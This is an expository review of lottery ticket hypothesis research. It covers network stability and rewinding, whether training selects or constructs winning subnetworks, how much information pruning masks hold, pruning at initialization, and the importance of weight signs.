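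For example, if the two copies have errors of 8% and 9% and the worst mixture has an error of 30%, the instability is 30 minus the average of 8.5, or 21.5 percentage points. The researchers tried 30 values of α and counted a network as stable if its instability was below 2 points. In a stable network, error stays low along the straight line between the two solutions, a property called linear mode connectivity.

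The four-weight network from earlier shows how a barrier can appear between two perfect solutions. The task is again to return positive numbers unchanged and zero for negative ones. Suppose one training run ends with both of neuron A's weights at 1 and both of B's at 0, and another ends with these values swapped. Both networks are always right. Halfway between them, all four weights are 0.5, and each neuron contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of a positive input. For x = 2, the output is 1 instead of 2, and the squared-error loss, ½(output − 2)², rises from 0 to 0.5.

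If the second run had also used neuron A, with weights of 0.5 and 2, the halfway point would have weights of 0.75 and 1.5. The output for x = 2 would be 2.25 and the loss only about 0.03. Two runs that learned the same thing in different parts of the network can therefore still have a high barrier between them.

### When networks become stable

LeNet was stable from step 0, with mixtures less than a percentage point worse than the trained copies. In the other four networks, two runs from identical random weights ended so far apart that some mixtures did no better than random guessing. The random weights alone hadn't settled where training would end. After a period of training, the weights did settle it:

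| Network | IMP subnetwork becomes stable | Dense network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | step 500 (0.8% of training) | step 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 (about 1.5%) | step 1,000 (about 1.5%) |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 5 (5.5%) | epoch 18 (20%) |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 6 (3.5%) | epoch 28 (16%) |

The subnetworks began to match the dense network's accuracy at about the same point where they became stable. Their training error also fell, reaching zero in ResNet-20 and VGG-16, so rewinding made the subnetworks easier to optimize and didn't just reduce memorization.

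A larger k also leaves the two copies less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, the researchers trained the copies of the dense ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run regardless of k, and the results didn't change.

These coincidences hold for heavily pruned networks. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also gives results at many other sizes, which fall into three ranges:

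| What can match the dense network | Weights left in ResNet-20 | Weights left in VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Even randomly pruned networks | more than 80% | more than 16.8% |
| Only IMP subnetworks, from a suitable step k | 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
| Neither, at any step tried | less than 13.4% | less than 1.2% |

At intermediate sparsities (51.2% to 13.4% of weights remaining for ResNet-20, and 6.9% to 1.5% for VGG-16), IMP subnetworks became stable and matching at about the same step. Most of the dense networks are unstable at step 0 and still train well, so stability can't be a general requirement for accuracy. It seems to matter once a network has little excess capacity.

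The ranges also explain part of the disagreement between Liu and colleagues and Frankle and Carbin, because researchers who prune lightly will tend to conclude that the initial values are irrelevant. In VGG-19 trained with warmup, Frankle and colleagues found that subnetworks with new random weights matched the dense network with up to 80% of the weights removed, while subnetworks with their original weights matched it with up to 99% removed.

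### The inference to construction

ResNet-50 provides the cleanest comparison because the researchers pruned it in one shot. The mask comes from a single ordinary training run and doesn't depend on k, so the subnetworks being compared have the same connections and differ only in their starting values. The subnetwork reaches 73.7% accuracy when it starts from the random values of step 0. It matches the dense network's 76.1% when it starts from the values those connections have at about epoch 5, after the dense network has processed some six million labeled images. In this case, training produced the useful starting values.

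These results also count against the argument from size, that larger networks should contain better tickets. VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights, about 55 times as many as LeNet, but IMP found no winning ticket in it with standard settings. This isn't a pure test of size, because CIFAR-10 is a harder task than MNIST. Small size doesn't guarantee success either, since IMP with standard settings also failed on ResNet-20, which has about 274,000 weights, hardly more than LeNet.

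The instability of the dense networks is a further difficulty for the selection view. If the initial weights determined which subnetwork would win, changing the order of the training images shouldn't change the outcome so much. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to some step, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to solutions separated by a barrier. This sensitivity faded quickly as training continued. Wider networks, shallower networks and longer warmup all reduced it near initialization, but even in combination they didn't eliminate it.

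A defender of selection can reasonably answer that the random network contains many adequate candidates and that small accidents decide which one wins. This is compatible with Jerne's theory of antibodies, since more than one antibody may fit an antigen, but it gives up the idea that the initial weights single out a winner. More recent authors have tended to favor construction. *One Loop, Two Gains* takes the success of rewinding to mean that early training supplies biases that determine whether a subnetwork is viable.

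### Brief training and gentler training

A subnetwork needs only a little training before the reset. For ResNet-20, it is 500 batches of 128 images, which is slightly more than one pass through the 50,000 training images and less than 1% of all training. It would be odd to say that training had built the solution by then. It may have changed only a few properties of the weights, such as their signs, which a later section examines. But the number of steps is a poor measure of what they accomplish, and 500 steps were enough to determine roughly where the subnetwork's training would end.

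Gentler training gives a more direct reply, because in some networks it makes rewinding unnecessary. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the same researchers also tried a low learning rate of 0.01 and a long warmup over 30,000 of the 63,000 steps. These subnetworks all start from step 0:

| Network and settings | Weights left | Dense network | Original weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, low rate | 8.6% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
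| ResNet-20, warmup | 8.6% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16, low rate | 5.5% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| VGG-16, warmup | 1.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% |

All four networks have winning tickets, and all four tickets are stable from step 0. The initial weights come from the same random distribution as before, so the earlier failures can't show that such weights are a useless starting point. Whether a subnetwork is a winning ticket depends on the training procedure as well as the weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) likewise notes that large batches, small learning rates and the choice of optimizer can all counteract SGD noise.

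The ResNet-20 tickets match dense networks that are two or three points worse than the standard one, so a critic could say that the gentler settings make success easier. This objection is weak for VGG-16 with warmup, where the dense network loses only 0.3 points compared with standard training. A ticket with 1.5% of the weights comes within half a point of the standard dense network, so the random values were good enough for VGG-16.

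On ImageNet, ResNet-50 subnetworks reset to step 0 failed even though the standard schedule that Frankle and colleagues used already included five epochs of warmup. The evidence that training must build the weights is therefore strongest for large networks on hard tasks. For small networks, newer experiments still show an advantage for the original weights. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a small convolutional network with 10% of its weights left reached 83.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained from its original values and 80.92% from new ones, compared with 84.87% for the dense network.

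### Random masks fail even after rewinding

Early training doesn't seem to simply turn bad weights into good ones throughout the network. If it did, any reasonable subset of the weights at step k should make a good starting point. But in the heavily pruned networks of *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, randomly pruned subnetworks never became stable or matched the dense network, whatever the rewinding step. LeNet was a partial exception, since its random subnetworks were close to stable but still didn't match the dense network.

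By step k, then, some sets of connections are much better starting points than others, and a good subnetwork needs both the right connections and some training. This is evidence against a pure construction view, but it doesn't prove that the winning connections were special at initialization. IMP may simply select the connections where training later built useful features, as it might have done in LeNet.

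### A failed search and an absent ticket

The construction view needs more evidence than IMP's failure at step 0. IMP tests only one mask per round out of an enormous number, so even repeated failures can't prove that no good subnetwork exists at initialization. Frankle and colleagues acknowledged that equally good subnetworks might be present at that point and that IMP might be unable to find them.

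The stability results give a specific reason to suspect IMP's search method. According to 2022 work by Paul and colleagues, summarized in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an IMP mask identifies a part of weight space that crosses a particular region of low error, and IMP works because SGD is robust enough to return to that region. If the retrained subnetwork moves toward a different region, the mask is a poor guide to which connections it needs there. IMP would then fail at step 0 even if the random weights contained an excellent ticket for some other mask.

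McDermott and Parhi (2025), in *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, tested this possibility by changing how IMP chooses its mask. Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images, designed so that training on them gives similar results to training on the real data. They ran IMP on 1 to 50 of these images per category, always resetting the weights to step 0, and then trained the resulting subnetworks on real images.

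In a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-10 on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, the dense network and the ordinary IMP subnetworks were unstable at step 0, but the subnetworks found with distilled data were stable. The masks from the two methods were almost unrelated even when they came from the same initial weights, so distilled data produced a very different kind of subnetwork that ordinary IMP did not find.

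These subnetworks were stable, but they trained to a higher loss than the ones from ordinary IMP. McDermott and Parhi suspect that distilled images leave out unusual details of the real data. Weights that capture such details make the loss change more sharply as the weights move, but they also help the network learn. The researchers therefore combined the methods, pruning for eight rounds with distilled data, which leaves about 17% of the weights, and then continuing with ordinary IMP on real data, still resetting to step 0.

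On subsets of ImageNet, this produced winning tickets with a tenth as many weights as the smallest ones ordinary IMP could find. At high levels of pruning, these tickets performed about as well as subnetworks rewound to epoch 3. In these cases the random initial weights already contained good tickets, and rewinding had made up for a weakness in the search.

The timing results link a subnetwork's success to its own stability. ResNet-50's subnetworks became stable and matching at around epoch 5, 13 epochs before the dense network became stable. This supports a narrower claim than the one McDermott and Parhi attribute to earlier work, that tickets exist when the dense network is stable. It is therefore worth looking for stable subnetworks inside unstable dense networks.

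Their result leaves the question open for larger problems. It covers ten categories, far fewer than ImageNet's thousand, and current distillation methods lose too much information on complex datasets. Even for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, subnetworks reset to step 0 stopped matching the dense network once about 40% of the weights were removed, regardless of which data was used to choose the mask.

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, by Arora and Teuscher, presents a search method that is a stronger competitor to IMP on standard networks. The method freezes the weights at step k and looks for a mask that makes the subnetwork's outputs resemble the dense network's at that step. With 0.7% of the weights left, ResNet-20 then trained to 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.3% for IMP with rewinding, and the search was about 12 times faster.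 Both accuracies are far below the dense network's, so neither subnetwork is matching. With 1.44% of the weights left, the two methods were nearly equal, at 80.26% and 80.90%.

For these results, however, Arora and Teuscher trained ResNet-20 for 7.5 of 160 epochs and ResNet-50 for 18 of 90 before the search, rather than starting from step 0. They chose those points because the benefits of rewinding level off around there. Even with a much better search, they considered some early training necessary for the best results at extreme sparsity.

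They also ran a version of the search on untrained weights as a check. In both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the resulting subnetworks trained to higher accuracy than copies with new random weights or shuffled masks, especially after heavy pruning. So under standard learning rates, the original random values can matter if the mask suits them. But this search chose its masks by how well the frozen random weights already performed on the labeled images. The mask was therefore fitted to the original values, which weakens the comparison with new random values, as it does in Frankle and Carbin's control.

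## The view that choosing a mask is itself learning

Random weights contain no information about a task, so any information a masked random network has about the task must come from the mask. On the mask-learning view, choosing a mask is therefore a way of learning the task, and finding a good subnetwork at initialization is weaker evidence about training than it seems.

### Random networks contain the wrong answers too

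The proofs about large random networks show that a good subnetwork is present before training, which seems to favor selection, but they apply equally to bad subnetworks. In the theorem of Pensia and colleagues, one successful draw of random weights contains a close copy of every target network of a given shape, whatever the target computes.

Suppose the target is a trained digit classifier with one output neuron per digit. Swapping the output neurons for 3 and 8 gives a network of the same shape that labels every 3 as an 8. The swap leaves the spectral norms unchanged, so the theorem covers this network too. Ten outputs have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. For each good classifier, the random network therefore also contains 3,628,799 versions with the outputs reordered, and 1,334,961 of those assign the wrong label to every digit.

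Ramanujan and colleagues give an informal argument with the same consequence. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork comes close enough to a trained network to match its accuracy. With S subnetworks, the chance that none is close enough is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the random network gets wider, however small q is. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights. The argument applies whether or not the trained network is accurate.

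A large enough box of letter tiles can spell the answer to any exam question, along with every wrong answer of the same length, so the presence of the right answer reveals nothing about the exam. This argument is weaker for smaller random networks, which may contain some functions and lack others. The four-weight network, for example, has no mask that computes 3x. The argument also settles little about winning tickets, which have to train well but needn't compute anything useful before training.

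### How much information a mask can hold

The best ImageNet supermask keeps 30% of the 69 million weights in a random Wide ResNet-50. The binary entropy of 0.3 is about 0.88, so such a mask can hold up to 0.88 bits per weight. That comes to about 61 million bits, or about three bits for each weight it keeps. The subnetwork is as accurate as a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights. Storing that ResNet-34 in the same space would leave slightly less than three bits for each of its weights.

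The search for the mask also looks a lot like training. Edge-popup uses gradient descent to adjust 69 million scores, one for each weight, over 100 passes through the labeled images. Ramanujan and colleagues took their ImageNet settings from a standard recipe for training ResNets. Edge-popup adjusts as many numbers as ordinary training does, but each score can only switch a weight between zero and its random value.

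The 61 million bits are an upper limit, and the mask may contain much less information about the task. ImageNet's labels hold at most about 12 million bits (1.2 million labels with a thousand possible values each), although a mask can also reflect the images themselves. Some of a mask's choices are probably arbitrary. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) reports training runs that started from the same weights and differed only in the order of the data. Magnitude pruning removed some weights in certain runs and kept them in others, which suggests there may be no single best mask.

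The rarer good masks are, the more information a search must supply. If a share r of all masks is good enough, picking one of them takes log₂(1/r) bits. In the four-weight network, three of the 16 masks solve the task, so a search needs only 2.4 bits. For the Wide ResNet-50, the experiments don't establish r. Random masks perform at chance in the networks where researchers have tried them, so good masks must be rare, but this doesn't show whether finding one takes thousands of bits or tens of millions.

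### Masks that repeat part of training

Zhou and colleagues concluded that "masking is training" by looking at the weights that pruning removes. Pruning a weight sets it to zero and stops it from changing later. To separate the two effects, they repeated iterative pruning on LeNet and three small convolutional networks but froze the pruned weights at their initial values. The networks did significantly worse than with zeros, except at high levels of pruning, where a large number of zeros leaves many dead connections. If the pruned weights were simply unimportant, their frozen values shouldn't have mattered.

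One proposed explanation is that training was moving most of the pruned weights toward zero anyway. For example, if a weight starts at 0.05 and shrinks to 0.01 during training, setting it to zero puts it closer to its trained value than leaving it at 0.05.

They tested this explanation by setting a pruned weight to zero only if it had moved toward zero during training, and otherwise freezing it at its initial value. These networks did as well as ordinary tickets at low levels of pruning and better at high levels. Two controls strengthen the result. Zeroing the same number of pruned weights at random did significantly worse, and zeroing those that had moved away from zero did worse still, even compared with leaving every pruned weight at its initial value. The best results came from also applying the rule to the surviving weights, so that any that had shrunk during training started the next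 round at zero.

This is good evidence that magnitude masks preserve part of the result of training, at least in small networks. But a mask can't reproduce a weight's growth, so the rest is lost. Bebchuk and Shavit saw the effects of both masking and further training in a network that computes a logical formula. They reset the weights to their initial values and kept only the 25% of first-layer weights that were largest after training. Removing the rest was enough to create many of the weight patterns that encode features of the formula. Training the remaining weights then created many more and raised accuracy from 85.6% to 96.3%.

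With rewinding, too, the mask supplies information that the early weights lack. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a random mask, or one that removes the weights that are smallest at the early step, leads to higher error after training than an IMP mask.

### Counting the mask as parameters

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, turned the idea that masks store information into a theorem. They define the effective parameter count of a pruned network, leaving out logarithmic factors, as

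p_eff = I(m; D) + E‖m‖₁.

E‖m‖₁ is the average number of weights that the mask keeps. I(m; D) is the mutual information between the mask m and the training data D, which is the number of bits of information the data provide about the mask. This is zero for a pruning method that ignores the data, so its networks have only as many effective parameters as remaining weights.

The theorem extends an earlier result, the "law of robustness" of Bubeck and Sellke. Suppose there are n training examples with d inputs each, and the labels contain random noise with average variance σ². A network f whose mean squared error on these examples is σ² − ε or less must have fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every such network satisfies

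Lip(f) ≥ C × ε × √(nd / p_eff),

where C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. If a network has few effective parameters and still fits noisy data this closely, its output must be able to change sharply in response to small changes in the input. For a fixed ε, a smooth network needs an effective parameter count of order nd.

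The proof starts from the fact that a network's training error can fall below the noise level only if its output correlates with the noise in the labels. For any single smooth function fixed in advance, this correlation is tiny. This step assumes isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of the input rarely take values far from their average. Isoperimetry holds for high-dimensional bell curves, and the theorem also allows mixtures of distributions that satisfy it. A large correlation is therefore possible only if the data influenced the choice of function. The information in that choice is at most the information in the mask plus the information in the remaining weights, and p_eff is the sum of these two amounts.

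If a mask keeps 5% of a network's p weights and ignores the data, the network has about 0.05p effective parameters. A mask from IMP that keeps the same share could hold up to 0.29p bits about the data, nearly six times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as masks get sparser. By Kumar and colleagues' count, a winning ticket therefore isn't really a small network, even though it has few weights. They think this may explain why winning tickets exist but are so hard to find without training the dense network.

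The comparison makes the mask look more important than the full theorem does. In the theorem, each surviving weight counts as log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε) bits, where W is the greatest distance between two settings of the weights and J limits how fast the output changes with them. This factor is about six or more whenever the weights can change the output by at least ε. With 5% of the weights left, even a mask filled to capacity would then at most double the effective parameter count. IMP masks may also fall far short of their capacity.

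Mutual information is hard to measure in networks of realistic size, so Kumar and colleagues mostly tested the theory indirectly:

- They trained pruned networks on very noisy versions of three datasets and counted how many examples each could memorize. Networks pruned by IMP or by magnitude after training memorized more than equally sparse networks pruned at initialization.
- They tracked how strongly a network's output correlated with label noise during IMP. The correlation rose in each round of training and fell with each pruning. It began to break down after about nine rounds, when roughly a tenth of the weights remained. In separate runs without pruning, corrupting the gradients with noise made the correlation vanish, which suggests that the information enters through the gradients.
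- They estimated the mutual information directly in a network with 21 parameters and six training examples. Masks from IMP and from magnitude pruning after training contained more information about the data than masks chosen at initialization.

These results agree with the theory, but they come from small networks and measure the ability to memorize noise rather than accuracy on new examples. High mutual information between the mask and the data is also only a necessary condition, since a mask that simply encoded the training images would have very high mutual information and be useless. The theorem doesn't apply to large language models that see each example once, because they don't fit their training data below the noise level.

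### Masks chosen before training

If good masks need information from training, masks chosen before training should do worse. Several methods try to choose a mask at initialization by scoring each weight. SNIP multiplies the weight by its gradient to estimate how much the loss depends on it. GraSP estimates how removing the weight would affect the gradients, and SynFlow measures the strength of the paths through the weight without using any data.

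*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods with magnitude pruning, applied before or after training. All four ways of pruning at initialization generally did better than random pruning but worse than magnitude pruning after training. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, while pruning after training could remove 93.1%.

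The researchers then shuffled each mask within its layers. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for every method that pruned at initialization. Drawing new random values for the surviving weights didn't reduce accuracy either. For GraSP, even reversing the scores, so that the weights scored as most important were removed, made no difference. The useful information in these masks was how many weights to keep in each layer, which only a few dozen numbers can specify in a network of this kind.

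Masks found after training lost accuracy under the same tests. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning improved when Frankle and colleagues applied them partway through training, and became more sensitive to shuffling as they improved. But the improvement was slow. In ResNet-20, magnitude pruning did not match the accuracy of a mask from the end of training, used with weights from step 1,000, until it was applied at step 25,000.

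Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, went further and corrupted the data used to choose the mask. They assigned random labels to the CIFAR-10 images and scrambled the pixels, chose masks with SNIP, GraSP or one-shot magnitude pruning after training on the corrupted data, reset the weights to step 0, and trained the subnetworks on the real images. The subnetworks did as well as those with masks from real data. Su and colleagues then skipped the data altogether and drew random masks that kept fewer weights in deeper layers, following a simple formula. Here are their results for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where the dense network reached 94.62%:

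| Subnetwork | 90% of weights removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 92.81% | 87.94% |
| GraSP | 92.79% | 89.21% |
| One-shot ticket, weights reset to step 0 | 92.61% | 88.92% |
| Random mask, layer sizes from the formula | 92.97% | 89.10% |
| Mask and weights from after training | 94.14% | 90.83% |
| The same, with weights shuffled within layers | 92.38% | 88.52% |

The one-shot ticket's mask came from a complete training run, so it may have contained a lot of information about the data. If so, that information didn't help when the weights were reset to step 0, since a random mask did equally well. It did help when the surviving weights kept their trained values, but not when those values were shuffled. These results support the mask-learning view but also limit it, because a mask's usefulness depends on the weights it is used with.

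Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling and reinitializing barely change the distribution of the surviving weights in each layer, and offered this as a possible reason why neither does any harm. More recent theory suggests that the masks aren't all equally empty. Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, studied a network with one hidden layer as it becomes infinitely wide. They proved that random and magnitude masks approach a uniform pattern, in which every connection is equally likely to survive. SNIP gives the connection from input i to hidden neuron j a score proportional to

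|xᵢ| × |aⱼ| × |σ′(hⱼ)| × |θᵢⱼ|,

where xᵢ is the input, aⱼ is the neuron's output weight, σ′(hⱼ) is the slope of its activation function and θᵢⱼ is the connection's initial weight. SNIP's mask therefore favors connections from inputs with large values, and GraSP's does the same in this limit. With digits, it would keep more connections from the bright pixels in the middle than from the black edges.

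That is information about the data, and shuffling would destroy it. But the derivation uses a single training example, whose label scales every score by the same factor and so doesn't change the ranking. The mask in this model therefore reflects which inputs are active but not the correct label. Convolutional networks may benefit little even from this information about inputs, because their filters slide over the whole image and don't have separate connections for each pixel.

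Other recent experiments still find a gap between these methods and pruning after training. *One Loop, Two Gains* reports that three criteria for pruning at initialization did moderately worse than the dense network, though clearly better than random pruning. Its explanation is that a weight's importance before training poorly predicts its importance afterward. Arora and Teuscher attribute the gap to scoring each weight separately, although the effect of removing one weight depends on which others remain. In VGG-16, the masks from SNIP and GraSP often did worse than IMP masks even on the quantities SNIP and GraSP are meant to optimize.

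The masks that their own search found on untrained weights did lose accuracy when shuffled. This doesn't contradict *No Free Prune*, because the search still has to extract information from the data even though it doesn't train the weights. It makes as many passes through the labeled images as ordinary training does.

### What remains of the contrast with construction

Someone who thinks training selects subnetworks can accept nearly all of this evidence, because the information in any selective process lies in what gets chosen. When an antigen stimulates certain cells to multiply, the resulting mix of cells contains information about the antigen. Biologists still call this selection because the antigen didn't shape the antibodies. By the same reasoning, choosing a mask is selection, however many bits the mask holds.

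*No Free Prune* contains a good example for this reply, though the paper uses it for another purpose. In it, someone tests every possible subnetwork on the data and keeps the best one. The winning mask would have high mutual information with the data, even though no weights had changed. This is about as pure as selection gets, so high mutual information can't be a sign of construction. The reply seems right about that, but it concedes that selecting a subnetwork is a way of learning. Selection still differs from construction in the kind of stock it draws on and the kind of search it uses.

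The rarity of good candidates matters because any training counts as selection if the stock of candidates is large enough. A computer stores each weight with a limited number of bits, so even ordinary training "selects" its result from the finite set of possible weight settings. Saying that training selects is informative only if the stock is small enough for its contents to matter. Choosing one antibody from a stock of ten million, roughly Jerne's figure, takes about 23 bits of information. If finding a good mask takes millions of bits, the search accounts for most of the result.

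It also matters whether a candidate works before it is selected. An antibody can already bind its antigen, which is how the body finds it. A supermask's subnetwork would give the right answers if it ran alone, but inside the random dense network the other weights overwhelm its output. Edge-popup finds the subnetwork because the gradient indicates which missing connections would help, whereas an antigen can only favor cells that already exist. Edge-popup tries too few masks to succeed by trial and error. Its 100 passes through ImageNet cover about 120 million images, so even if it changed its mask after every image, it would try fewer than 2^27 of roughly 2^61,000,000 masks.

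The last difference is whether the process alters the parts it keeps. An ordinary supermask leaves every surviving weight at its random value, which is the best reason to call it selection. Masks that can flip signs are a less clear case, because they change a weight's sign but not its magnitude. SGD goes beyond selection because it changes the values of the weights. In Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets, the mask selected the connections, but training set their final strengths and moved the surviving weights further than the weights that pruning removed.

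## What a winning ticket needs from its initial weights

When Frankle and Carbin gave their LeNet tickets new random values, they simultaneously changed each weight's size, its sign, and its relationship to the weights around it. If only one of these properties matters, a ticket doesn't need its exact original values, and that property could come from another source.

### New sizes with the original signs

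Zhou and colleagues separated size from sign in LeNet and the three small convolutional networks. They kept the masks from iterative magnitude pruning and gave the surviving weights new starting values in three ways:

- fresh random draws from the original distribution
- the surviving weights' own initial values, shuffled within each layer
- one constant size for a whole layer, with a plus or minus sign

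None of these versions trained as well as the original ticket. All three improved when each new value kept the sign of the value it replaced, and the shuffled and constant versions then did about as well as the original. The constant version retained only the signs of the initial weights, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that the signs were the only crucial part.

This may also explain why Frankle and Carbin's tickets tolerated so much random noise in their initial weights. Noise with half the standard deviation of the original weights reverses only about 15% of the signs in a layer, and a smaller share among the large initial weights that are common in tickets. Noise with three times the standard deviation reverses about 40%, and redrawing the weights reverses half.

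Zhou and colleagues suggested that SGD can easily change a weight's size but has difficulty moving it through zero. Their supermasks that kept only large weights with unchanged signs fit this account less well. These masks did so well without training, but gave slightly worse accuracy than ordinary masks once the weights were trained, possibly because there were sometimes too few such weights and the remaining places were filled at random.

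### Disturbing larger networks early in training

The result about signs didn't carry over to deeper networks. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, worked mainly with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where IMP needs rewinding to about step 500. Rewinding to a point after step 2,000 brought essentially no further gain. The researchers wanted to know which part of the change in those early steps was useful. They kept the masks, disturbed the weights from step 500 or step 2,000 in various ways, and then trained the subnetworks:

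| Starting weights | Result with step 500 | Result with step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Later signs, sizes from step 0 | no better than step 0 | part of the benefit |
| Later sizes, signs from step 0 | much better than step 0 | part of the benefit |
| Shuffled within each layer | no better than step 0 | no better than step 0 |
| Shuffled within each layer, but only among weights of the same sign | slightly better than a free shuffle | much better than a free shuffle |
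| Random noise added | tolerates 0.5 to 1 times the initial spread | tolerates 1 times the spread, with some benefit left at 2 |

At step 500, the weights' sizes mattered more than their signs, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues had found. By step 2,000 the signs were useful too, although only 9% of them had changed since step 500. The failed shuffles also show that random draws from the same overall distribution can't replace the early weights, because it matters which weight has which value.

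Larger disturbances generally reduced the subnetwork's final accuracy more, with a correlation of about −0.7 at both steps. The swaps of signs and sizes fit this pattern least well, since they disturbed the weights by similar amounts but had very different effects. Kwok and colleagues later found that the direction of a disturbance matters later in training but not near initialization.

Frankle and colleagues also tested whether training on a different task could prepare the weights for IMP. They first trained the dense ResNet-20 to recognize how far an image had been rotated, which requires no category labels, and then ran IMP from the resulting weights. Forty epochs of this worked about as well as 500 steps (1.25 epochs) of ordinary training, as did 40 epochs on blurred images with correct labels. Training on random labels didn't help, and more than ten epochs of it did harm. The useful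 early changes therefore depend on the images but not necessarily on the labels, though labels make them happen about 32 times as fast.

Training on the rotation task helped only when the dense network was trained on it. Subnetworks trained on it after pruning did no better than subnetworks reset to step 0. The dense network seems able to make some change that a sparse one can't, and later work suggests that this change may involve the signs of the weights.

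### How a wrong sign can defeat the right mask

Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, analyzed a single ReLU neuron with one input x, an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a. Its task is the one from the four-weight example, to return positive numbers unchanged and zero for negative ones. The two weights start at the same size with random signs, and training takes very small steps. This is what happens in each case:

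| Sign of w | Sign of a | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | the product a × w reaches 1, and the neuron solves the task |
| + | − | both weights shrink toward zero and stay there |
| − | + or − | the neuron responds only to negative x, where the right answer is zero, so its output shrinks to zero |

In the second row, the output for positive x is too low, so SGD raises a. While a is negative, lowering w also raises the output, so SGD lowers w. The two weights approach zero together, each slowing the other down, and neither crosses it. Three of the four equally likely sign combinations fail, even though the network has exactly the connections it needs.

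Suppose the neuron instead has many inputs, of which only the first matters. It switches on when the weighted sum of all its inputs is positive, so it responds to many examples in which the first input is positive even if the first weight is negative. Training can then make that weight positive. The weights on the other inputs shrink, so magnitude pruning finds the right mask. IMP then resets the first weight to its negative starting value, which leaves a one-input neuron whose weight training can't make positive.

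Learning rate rewinding avoids this failure because it never resets the trained weights. But it can't correct a negative outgoing weight, which never changes sign in this model, so it still fails half the time, compared with three quarters for IMP. An experiment with ten inputs agreed with the proof.

The model helps reconcile Zhou and colleagues' inference that weights have trouble crossing zero with the finding that many weights in ResNet-20 change sign within the first ten steps. Crossing zero may be seriously difficult mainly in sparse networks, because they have few other weights to help a neuron respond to the right examples.

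Gadhikar and Burkholz found a similar pattern in ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. With learning rate rewinding, most sign corrections happened in the early pruning rounds, while the network was still dense, and the signs then stayed largely fixed. With IMP, the trained signs kept flipping from round to round, even though they rewound the weights to an early training step rather than to initialization. When they gave IMP the mask and signs from learning rate rewinding, it matched that method's accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, despite resetting the sizes of the weights in every round.

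### Signs from a finished training run

In large networks, the initial signs of the weights are a poor guide to the signs a sparse network needs. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three methods that reduced it to 10% of its weights. AC/DC alternates between dense and sparse training, RiGL uses gradients to decide which missing connections to restore, and STR gradually pushes small weights to zero. With all three, about half of the final signs differed from the initial ones, as would be expected by chance if the two were unrelated.

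The researchers then started new sparse networks from each method's final mask, combined with either its learned signs or its learned sizes. The other property was random. These are the accuracies after training:

| Starting weights for the learned mask | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs and sizes | 70.6% | 71.89% | 68.38% |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
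| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97% | 73.32% | 71.7% |
| Signs from epoch 30, random sizes | 74.89% | 73.7% | 73.91% |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| The original method | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |

The weights' final signs recovered all of the original accuracy, while their final sizes recovered almost none. Signs from epoch 10 already brought accuracy within two points of the original.

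The sign of a weight holds at most one bit. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the signs in a subnetwork with 10% of them hold at most about 2.5 million bits, while a mask of that sparsity can hold up to about 12 million bits. The signs add at most about a fifth to the mask's capacity, but without them the learned masks lost between two and five points of accuracy. Gadhikar and colleagues found that the learned masks did no better than a random mask when their weights were random, so the information in a mask may be useless without signs that fit it.

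These results seem to contradict the failure of signs in ResNet-20. One difference is that Frankle, Schwab and Morcos took their signs from step 500 or 2,000, early in training. *Find A Winning Sign*, by Oh, Baik and Lee, gives another explanation based on the normalization layers. Their scale settings start at 1 and almost always stay positive, and their shift settings start at 0, so preserving signs preserves nothing these layers learned. In tests on CIFAR-100 with several architectures, resetting the normalization settings made signs from learning rate rewinding no better than random ones in most architectures. When the researchers kept the trained settings and randomized only the sizes of the other weights, the networks performed about as well as the ones that had supplied the signs.

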